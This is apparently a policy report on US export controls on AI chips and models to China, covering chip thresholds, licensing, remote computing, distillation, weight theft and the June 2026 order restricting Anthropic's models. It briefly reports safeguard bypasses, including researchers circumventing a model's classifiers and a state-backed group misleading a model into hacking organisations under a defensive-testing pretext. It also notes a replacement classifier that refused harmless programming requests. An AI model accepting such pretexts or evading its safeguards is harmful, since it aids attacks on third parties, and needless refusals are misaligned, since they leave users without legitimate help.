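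The figures below come from the makers' published speeds, except for Huawei's, which is an outside estimate.

| Chip | Maker | TPP | Position under American rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | Nvidia | 5,000 | Just above the 2022 threshold |
| H100 | Nvidia | 15,800 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | Nvidia | 15,800 | Legal to sell to China until late 2023 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 2,370 | Designed to fit the 2023 limits |
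| H200 | Nvidia | 15,800 | Available to China by licence from December 2025 |
| MI325X | AMD | 20,900 | The same |
| B200 | Nvidia | 36,000 | Restricted |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 12,500 | Chinese product |

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept the H100's arithmetic speed, slowed its connections to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result to China as the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which attracted worldwide attention in early 2025. For about a year, the United States withheld very little from Chinese buyers willing to program around the slower connections.

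BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by replacing the connection-speed test with one for performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) explains that this was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. The strictest control now applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second band covered somewhat weaker chips, including those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

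Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside both parts of that second band. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under 2,400, and on a chip of 814 square millimetres its density is 2.9, just under 3.2. It had about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. A model generating text must repeatedly read its learned numbers from memory, so memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. The H20 was therefore poor for training models but good for running them, a difference that TPP does not measure. The old Mtops ratings for supercomputers had a similar limitation.

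In its 2023 rules, BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop shipments from reaching China through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Chinese companies' foreign branches needed licences too.

### Equipment and memory

American companies make much of the equipment in a chip factory, but China could have bought many of the same kinds of machine from Japan and the Netherlands. Both countries introduced their own controls in 2023 after months of American pressure, but without a body like CoCom, and their lists did not fully match the American one.

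In December 2024 the Biden administration filled some of the gaps by applying American law abroad. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that BIS claimed authority over foreign-made chipmaking equipment if it contained any American chip, and told exporters to presume that all of it did. Reagan had tried something similar with the Soviet gas pipeline and infuriated his allies. This time the United States exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which already had comparable controls. The two governments best able to defeat the rule therefore had less reason to oppose it.

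The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory, which no Chinese company could yet make in quantity. This was sensible because a Chinese factory that produced a good processor would still need memory to go with it. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the rules as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry.

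Even so, the equipment embargo was far from complete. Chinese chipmakers spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the leading foreign toolmakers. Many of those purchases were legal, since older machines and factories faced lighter rules. Some buyers were probably stocking up before the next restriction. Five Chinese companies already under American restrictions were among the toolmakers' biggest customers between 2022 and 2024.

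### The diffusion rule and the H20

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, while China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries could buy almost none. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, each country in between had a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which it could double through an agreement with the US government.

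American firms disliked the quotas. A coalition letter published by SIIA (2024), a software industry association, warned that countries in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East might see them as an attempt to hold back their development, and might turn to Chinese suppliers. This was a reasonable long-term worry, but a country that turned to Huawei in 2025 would probably have found little to buy. In June of that year Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025 and that most or all of them would stay in China.

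In May 2025, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration did not issue a replacement for another eighteen months. In the meantime, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, companies in countries such as Singapore could fill data centers with advanced chips without a licence and rent the computing to Chinese customers.

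Policy on direct sales changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which amounted to a ban. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, which the company denied, and were discouraging Chinese firms from buying it.

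### Licensed sales of the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has better memory than the H100 and the same TPP, nearly seven times that of the H20. China would get the previous generation of chips while Nvidia's newer ones remained off limits, so the policy again resembled the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had rejected in 2022.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Exports of a chip to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers. The exporter had to certify that American buyers had enough supply, that production for China would not take up factory capacity they needed, and that the Chinese buyer had adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips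 first. The government was to receive a fee of 25 per cent.

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the normally confidential licensing records. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies had asked to sell China 3,444,160 chips, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter. That was more than seventeen times the basic quota of about 50,000 chips that a friendly country such as India would have had for three years under the diffusion rule.

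However, the records describe the chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The tables date from 11 May. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Kessler told the committee in July that very few shipments had begun. Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China. The approvals are therefore good evidence of what the administration was willing to sell, but the chips have probably made little difference to Chinese AI so far.

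About 31 per cent of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this "astonishing" and doubted that BIS had done a serious security review. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some of the buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, which weakens the criticism somewhat. But Alibaba and Tencent are among China's largest cloud companies, so a licence for either lets many other Chinese organisations use the chips, whether or not the company was listed when BIS approved it.

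### Renting what one may not buy

Export law traditionally governs goods, software and technical information that cross a border. When a Chinese company rents time on a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia while the company sends in data and gets back results. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to its rules, because the provider sent the customer no controlled product.

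A Chinese company could therefore legally use a chip that it was not allowed to own. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centers across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to Chinese technology firms. None of the older embargoes had faced this problem on such a scale. A Soviet shipyard, for example, needed milling machines on site to make its propellers.

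Renting has advantages for the country that controls the chips. A provider can cut off a customer's access, whereas a government can't recall a chip once it has been sold. The customer also can't take the chip apart or pass it to a weapons laboratory. But a Chinese company can train a model on rented chips, download the finished weights and run them at home for as long as it likes. Cutting off its access after that would only stop it from training more models on those chips. In this respect, the weights are like the know-how that the Bucy Report said could never be recalled.

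BIS announced a rule on rented computing on 15 November 2026 and filed it for public inspection the next day. TechSpot reported that it took effect immediately, but it actually took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. At 15,800 TPP for an H100, the limit works out as follows:

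12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA (2026) gives TechCrunch's figure of about 750. The number is about 330 for a B200, and it will keep falling as chips improve unless BIS raises the threshold.

The limit would have added about three months to the training of a model the size of DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported that V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, or about 57 days on its 2,048 H800s. A company renting 760 such chips would need about 153 days. The limit would add far more time to the much larger training runs of 2026, but it does not stop Chinese companies from renting enough computing for ordinary research.

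The rule also covers chips already delivered. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data center that already has its chips needs authorisation if it later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit. Centers that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Data centers that pool their work count as one. If a foreign center will not tell the exporter who its customers are, the exporter cannot assume that the center is within the limit. BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops, provided they do not generate anything new.

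The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to any recipient in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil without an American parent company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for dealings among approved companies. The rule formally cancelled the diffusion rule, including its controls on AI model weights.

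BIS may not have the power to do all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its authority to cloud computing. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it has not become law. A data center operator challenging the rule could ask why BIS had sought a power it now claims it already had. BIS's best reply would be that it is still regulating the chips, by placing a condition on how their owners use them, much as Western governments once did with computers sold to Soviet institutes.

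The administration was also divided. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the agency to issue it. McGuire took this to mean that the Commerce Department had resisted until the White House overruled it. If he is right, officials who did not want the rule must now decide the licences.

The restrictions on renting chips also fit poorly with those on buying them. The chips that BIS approved for direct sale to China had a combined TPP of at least 13.9 billion, more than a thousand times the amount that one foreign data center may now rent to Chinese companies without a licence. The two policies don't strictly contradict each other, since both kinds of deal need government permission, but it makes little sense to worry about 800 rented chips in Malaysia, which their owner can turn off, while approving 75,000 for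 a single buyer in China.

### Smuggling and enforcement

Outside estimates of how many AI chips smugglers took to China in 2024 range from about ten thousand to several hundred thousand, so the true number is very uncertain. Court cases suggest that the trade is substantial, although Nvidia's chief executive said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. At perhaps $40,000 a chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 60,000 chips.

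Officials rely on documents, and a dishonest exporter's documents can look correct. Norwegian and Japanese customs officers had the same difficulty with the propeller machines. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia, so it could inspect few of the sites where the chips were supposed to be.

Large-scale chip rental should be easier to police than smuggling, because a data center stays in one place and uses a lot of electricity. A server with eight H100s draws about ten kilowatts, so 760 chips need roughly a megawatt, and a large training cluster needs far more. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But regulators cannot tell from either figure who the customers are, and a company's ultimate owner can be hard to establish even when everyone involved is honest.

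Chips that report their location could help enforce export controls. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in, and customers can choose whether to use it. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make location checks compulsory for advanced AI chips and require companies to report diversion. Nvidia opposes the bill. Reuters reported in late November 2026 that Congress might include it in the annual defence bill it expected to pass in December. Some machine-tool makers already go further and disable a machine that its owner has moved. A location check would not, however, reveal who was using a chip remotely.

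Mast has also introduced a bill to let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China. It would limit the executive branch's discretion, which allowed H20 policy to change three times in five months.

### China's own chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC, a partly state-owned company in Shanghai, makes most of them. In 2023 SMIC surprised American officials by making a fairly advanced phone processor for Huawei without EUV, using deep-ultraviolet machines and repeated exposures. This method is slow and wasteful, and in early 2025 only about 40 per cent of Huawei's AI processors were reportedly usable. A company competing on price could not survive that for long. Huawei can tolerate the waste, as the Soviet bearing factories could, because it has state support and customers who often cannot buy anything better.

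Published figures for Huawei's output are forecasts and plans, because the company does not release a count.

| Year | AI chips | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | At most 200,000 | Kessler's testimony in June 2025 |
| 2026 | About 600,000 of the 910C | Huawei's reported plan in September 2025 |

The first figure may be too low, because Huawei had a stock of processors, reportedly more than two million, that TSMC had made to another company's order. BIS tightened its rules for chip factories in January 2025 and again in November 2026, partly to prevent this from happening again. If Huawei carried out its plan for 2026, the 910Cs would have a combined TPP of about 7.5 billion, and the H200s and MI325Xs that BIS approved in six months have nearly twice that. McGuire, who supports strict controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total output in 2026 would provide about 4 per cent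 as much computing power as Nvidia's.

Memory may be a tighter limit than processors. Huawei bought large stocks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 ban and has since announced memory of its own. Chinese memory makers are also trying to produce it but started years behind the South Korean firms.

China is also trying to make its own lithography machines. By early 2025 a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had reportedly built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government reportedly wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more likely. The engineers' role resembles that of Slater and Zippe, but an EUV machine has about 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers, far more than one person could remember.

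Beijing has also restricted imports. After discouraging purchases of the H20, it told large technology firms in September 2025 to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and later told state-funded data centers to remove foreign AI chips. In January 2026 it reportedly told customs agents that H200s could not enter the country, then approved some purchases later that month. An H200 sale therefore needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments, and each suspects that the sale helps the other. This is probably partly why so few of the approved chips had arrived by July.

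### Whether the controls slow China or help its chipmakers

Nvidia has long argued that the controls help Huawei. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, called them a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. Chinese customers who would have preferred Nvidia's chips had to buy Huawei's, and their money and complaints helped Huawei improve. Britain's export ban had protected Swiss makers of cotton machinery in the same way until Parliament relaxed it.

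But China already wanted its own chip industry. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and adopted a broader plan for self-sufficiency in 2015. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* dates the dispute over AI chips to 2018, so American pressure may have strengthened China's ambition before the 2022 rule but did not create it. Beijing also turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell, which suggests that it would have protected Huawei even without an embargo.

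The best evidence that the controls hurt comes from Chinese buyers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. Chinese companies have also rented computing abroad and bought smuggled chips, which they would have little reason to do if Huawei could supply them. The applications for 3.4 million chips are further evidence, although buyers who expect a quota tend to ask for more than they need.

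Huang's argument is weaker when one considers supply as well as demand. A ban on chips gives Huawei customers, but the bans on equipment and memory limit how many it can supply. As long as Huawei sells everything it can make, H200 sales would mostly add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. If Huawei had chips to spare, American sales would take customers from Huawei and keep Chinese programmers on Nvidia's software, which the programmers have strong reasons to prefer while they can get Nvidia's chips.

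The effect of the EUV ban on China depends on whether one measures using the machines or making them. If ASML had been free to sell to China, Chinese factories could have been using EUV machines by about 2020. If they first do so in 2030, with Chinese machines, the ban will have added about ten years to the lead in using them. But without the ban, China might not have tried so hard to build its own and might have kept buying from ASML well past 2030. The ban could therefore shorten the lead in making EUV machines.

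## Controlling the models themselves, 2025 to 2026

The United States restricts chips to limit which models Chinese companies can train, but a company that obtains a finished American model has less need to train its own. Training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, yet the result is a file of model weights that anyone with access can copy in hours. Competitors can also reproduce much of a model's ability without the file by training on the model's answers, reading the research behind it or hiring the people who built it.

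### Stolen and published weights

Most American laboratories keep their best models' weights on guarded servers. Customers send questions over the internet and get answers, but never receive the weights. This is possession control, and someone who wants the weights has to steal them or find an insider willing to leak them.

The size of a model's file makes it harder to steal. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, the numbers that make it up, takes up 2.8 terabytes if each weight needs one byte. A thief could copy that in about six hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the laboratory limits all traffic leaving its servers to a hundredth of that speed, the theft takes 26 days, and someone may notice. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, adopted a limit of this kind in May 2025. It said its protections were not meant to stop a state that specifically targeted it. In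 2024, RAND, an American research institute, listed 38 ways of stealing weights and judged that laboratories could not yet defend themselves against the most capable states.

The best-known leak of model weights happened without a break-in. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted a copy for anyone to download. Meta later published its models deliberately, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba now lead in open-weight models. A government can forbid its own companies to publish weights, but it has no authority over publishers in other countries. It also can't recall a file once it has been published, just as it couldn't recall Zimmermann's encryption program.

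In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion of these learned numbers. British and American government testers compared its hacking ability with that of closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, give the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software flaws it exploited fully enough to run its own code, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 |
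| Average progress in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Keeping weights closed therefore still protected something valuable. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal choosing between a closed model and Kimi K3, the practical difference would be smaller than the measured difference.

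### Distillation

A company that cannot get a model's weights can still distill the model, which means putting many questions to it and training another model to produce similar answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek published an unusually clear measurement of what distillation can achieve, using its own R1 model as the teacher. It trained a much smaller model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, and tested it on a difficult American school mathematics competition.

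| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| R1 | 79.8% |
| Smaller model trained on R1's examples | 72.6% |
| Smaller model trained by trial and error, without R1's examples | 47.0% |

The smaller model came within about seven points of R1 at a twentieth of its size, and did far better than it would have through practice alone. But the examples included R1's full reasoning, which American companies often hide. When OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 model in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason.

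Distillation also transfers a narrower range of abilities than one competition result suggests. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its confident style but gained little ability on tasks that their training examples did not cover. A company that only distils has to wait for its competitor's next model, much as Soviet engineers did for the next Western chip. It can avoid this by using the copied answers as a starting point for its own research.

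OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distillation in February 2026. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

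The three companies did not respond to reporters' questions about Anthropic's accusation. DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation in 2025, telling the reviewers of its R1 paper in *Nature* that it had not trained the model by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its training data included web pages with text written by OpenAI's models, as almost any large collection of recent web pages would.

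The figures need some caution because Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these companies and outsiders could not examine the account records. If the figures are right, DeepSeek's alleged exchanges came to less than a fifth of the examples it had used to distil its own model. The exchanges could have improved particular skills but are unlikely to explain DeepSeek's success. The other two companies' totals were large enough to matter much more.

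A laboratory can hide its model's reasoning, check customers' identities and close suspicious accounts. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operated. But the alleged campaign averaged only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer might also reach, so the laboratory has to notice that thousands of accounts are working together. The distiller can also buy access through resellers.

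### Published research and staff who move

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it stopped describing how it built its leading models. Secrecy about methods has not always lasted long. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that a model could become much better at mathematics by working through problems at length before answering, but did not publish the training method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1 with a full description of a method that worked. Knowing that the approach worked probably helped DeepSeek, as knowing that an atomic bomb could be built had helped the Soviet bomb project.

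A government could classify AI research, as the United States classified centrifuge research in 1960. This would hide some details of new methods. But American researchers also learn from published work, including DeepSeek's, and Chinese companies could still publish.

The law can deal with employees who take documents, but it can do much less about what they remember. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and the software that ran them while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI in 2025 and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, does not enforce agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor. Chinese employers worry about losing people too. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports,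 a measure with the same purpose as Britain's laws on emigrating artisans.

### The weight control of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule included the first American export control written for model weights. This control covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and JD Supra describes it as a worldwide licence requirement. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, says companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still send such weights to most places without a licence. The rule also applied to some models trained abroad, if the developer had used chips made with American technology.

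Large training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of an H100 chip's full speed. At that rate, reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly a month on 100,000 chips. This is about 25 times the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, so a developer that used computing efficiently could train a strong model while staying far below the threshold.

BIS did not control open-weight models. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, since there was little point in guarding a model when anyone could download a better one. Which closed models were worth controlling therefore depended partly on what Moonshot and its competitors chose to publish. Goodman's test for computer thresholds likewise ruled out controlling any machine that the target could already get.

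BIS never enforced this control, because the Trump administration gave up on the diffusion rule before companies had to comply with it. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the compliance date as 15 May 2025. The rule formally remained in the regulations until November 2026, although the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office. The control on weights was therefore still in the regulations when the government tried a much broader one.

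### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic first shared a Mythos model in April 2026, with a limited group of companies and institutions. The company warned that the model was too good at finding security flaws for wider release, according to Fortune (2026). On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, to help them defend their systems. Fable 5 went to the public and ran with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests they flag as dangerous.

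Researchers at Amazon found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026).

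Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the government had not detailed its concern in the letter and had described the evidence only verbally.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The fear was reasonable. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign, detected in September 2025, in which a group backed by the Chinese state got an earlier Anthropic model to attack about thirty organisations by telling it that the work was defensive testing. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, though only a few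 of the intrusions succeeded.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the Amazon finding was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the finding exposed a few minor flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

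Anthropic was defending its own product, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. If the claim is right, the order did not delay foreign intelligence services in getting the capability that had alarmed officials, because they could get it from a Chinese company. In a letter on 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

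The government's argument was stronger if it feared what the next person to bypass the safeguards might find. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, and Anthropic thought somebody would probably discover a general way past such safeguards eventually. The results for Kimi K3 also suggest that open-weight models could not yet replace the best closed ones. But officials ended the restrictions without removing the risk that someone would bypass the safeguards.

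On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time and kept the restrictions on Fable. He withdrew all the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing.

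### Whether using a model is an export

American export law covers technology as well as goods. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which is why Lutnick could try to restrict Anthropic's own staff. It is harder to say what a customer receives when he uses a model that stays on a server in America.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might control. The first is the model's weights, which fit the law best. Ordinary customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. The second is outputs, some of which, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also count as controlled technology. The third is any use of the model, however harmless the question, and Lutnick restricted this.

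If a factory in Vermont makes a propeller from a foreign shipyard's drawing and sends it to the shipyard, the factory has exported the propeller but not the milling machine. By the same reasoning, the government could require a licence for dangerous answers without treating every conversation as an export of the model. The government would then have to show that Anthropic could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

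Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the order was new. BIS had said in three opinions, published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. It had also never treated an AI model itself, separate from its weights or code, as controlled technology. Lutnick cited a law on emerging technologies and a regulation on foreign military intelligence. The regulation named particular countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to every foreigner.

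The members of Congress also asked whether the department had carried out the interagency consultation required by the law on emerging technologies. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no such review and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had meanwhile sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. Lutnick's withdrawal of the order did not settle whether he had been entitled to issue it.

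Holland & Knight note that the November rule on rented computing removed the 2025 control on model weights. This left the United States with no export control written specifically for weights, although the country had briefly restricted the use of two models.

### How allies reacted

Lutnick made no exception for allied countries, whose companies and government users lost access without warning. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The Edge Singapore reported that Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, told reporters the ban showed that the American government saw Europe "as an enemy". The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the European Union had to negotiate with the White House to get the models back because Anthropic could not restore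 access by itself.

The Trump administration had been trying to persuade other countries to adopt American AI. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the damage from the cutoff with that from the Snowden revelations of 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that one surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed everyone else. Kerry counts about 135 government-funded projects in 46 countries to develop AI under national control. Most of these must have begun before June 2026, so the cutoff strengthened an existing movement, much as the possibility of losing GPS had strengthened the case for Galileo.

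Few of these countries could replace the American models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that the cost of the leading models grows by two to three and a half times a year. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, pool their computing and keep open-weight models running on their own servers as a backup. Neither Washington nor Beijing could switch off a copy of Kimi K3 in a French data center, although Moonshot could stop publishing later models. An embargo that frightens allies may therefore win users for Chinese companies, even if it keeps the best American model out of China.

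### Release to selected users

A laboratory can instead give a few approved customers access to a new model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026. The laboratory knows who the users are, so it can watch for distillation and cut off anyone who misuses the model. The customers can look for flaws in their own software before attackers have an equally capable model. They never receive the weights, so a disloyal customer can pass on only the model's answers.

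Limiting a model to chosen customers works only as long as no competitor offers an equally capable one to everyone. It also gives a great deal of power to whoever chooses the customers. Kerry heard foreign diplomats complain that Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, was at first open only to Americans. A European power company needed to find the flaws in its software as much as an American one did, and attackers could exploit the same software in both places.

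The government became involved in these choices in June. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary cooperation with companies on releasing frontier models. Kerry says the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30 during negotiations. On 26 June, at the government's request, a second American developer released new models first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government. The company called this a "short-term step" while officials worked out a repeatable process, according to Mayer Brown. Axios reports that OpenAI had also been through government reviews that it called unsustainable.

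After the June order, Anthropic planned to keep the two-tier arrangement, with Fable for the public and Mythos for approved partners, and discussed with officials which American and foreign organisations to add. It also proposed common industry tests for judging the danger of a method that bypasses a model's safeguards. The criteria were how much the method adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. The first criterion would have been especially useful in June, because it would have made both sides compare Fable with the models that foreigners could already use. But the tests cover only safeguards, and even perfect safeguards would not stop a foreign laboratory from training an equally capable model and publishing the weights.

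## How long the American lead in AI is, and what sets its length

Most estimates put the best Chinese AI models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from dozens of tests into one scale. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a similar scale from tests it ran itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models only on hacking tasks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), estimated Kimi K3's position on Epoch's scale within days of the model's announcement.

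| Measured by | Models compared | Date | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Best open-weight and best closed, on hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
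| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and the American frontier | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relayed the last figure in late November 2026. Comparing open-weight models with closed ones is close to comparing Chinese models with American ones, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

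Estimates of the lead differ partly because they count from different dates. Epoch takes the best Chinese score on a given day and counts back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within a point as equal. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5 when it came out in April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5. But American models had stayed near GPT-5's level until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so Epoch's rule gives a lag of five months. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5 and counted from GPT-5's release. Eight months is the better figure here, since a lead begins when one side first has a capability.

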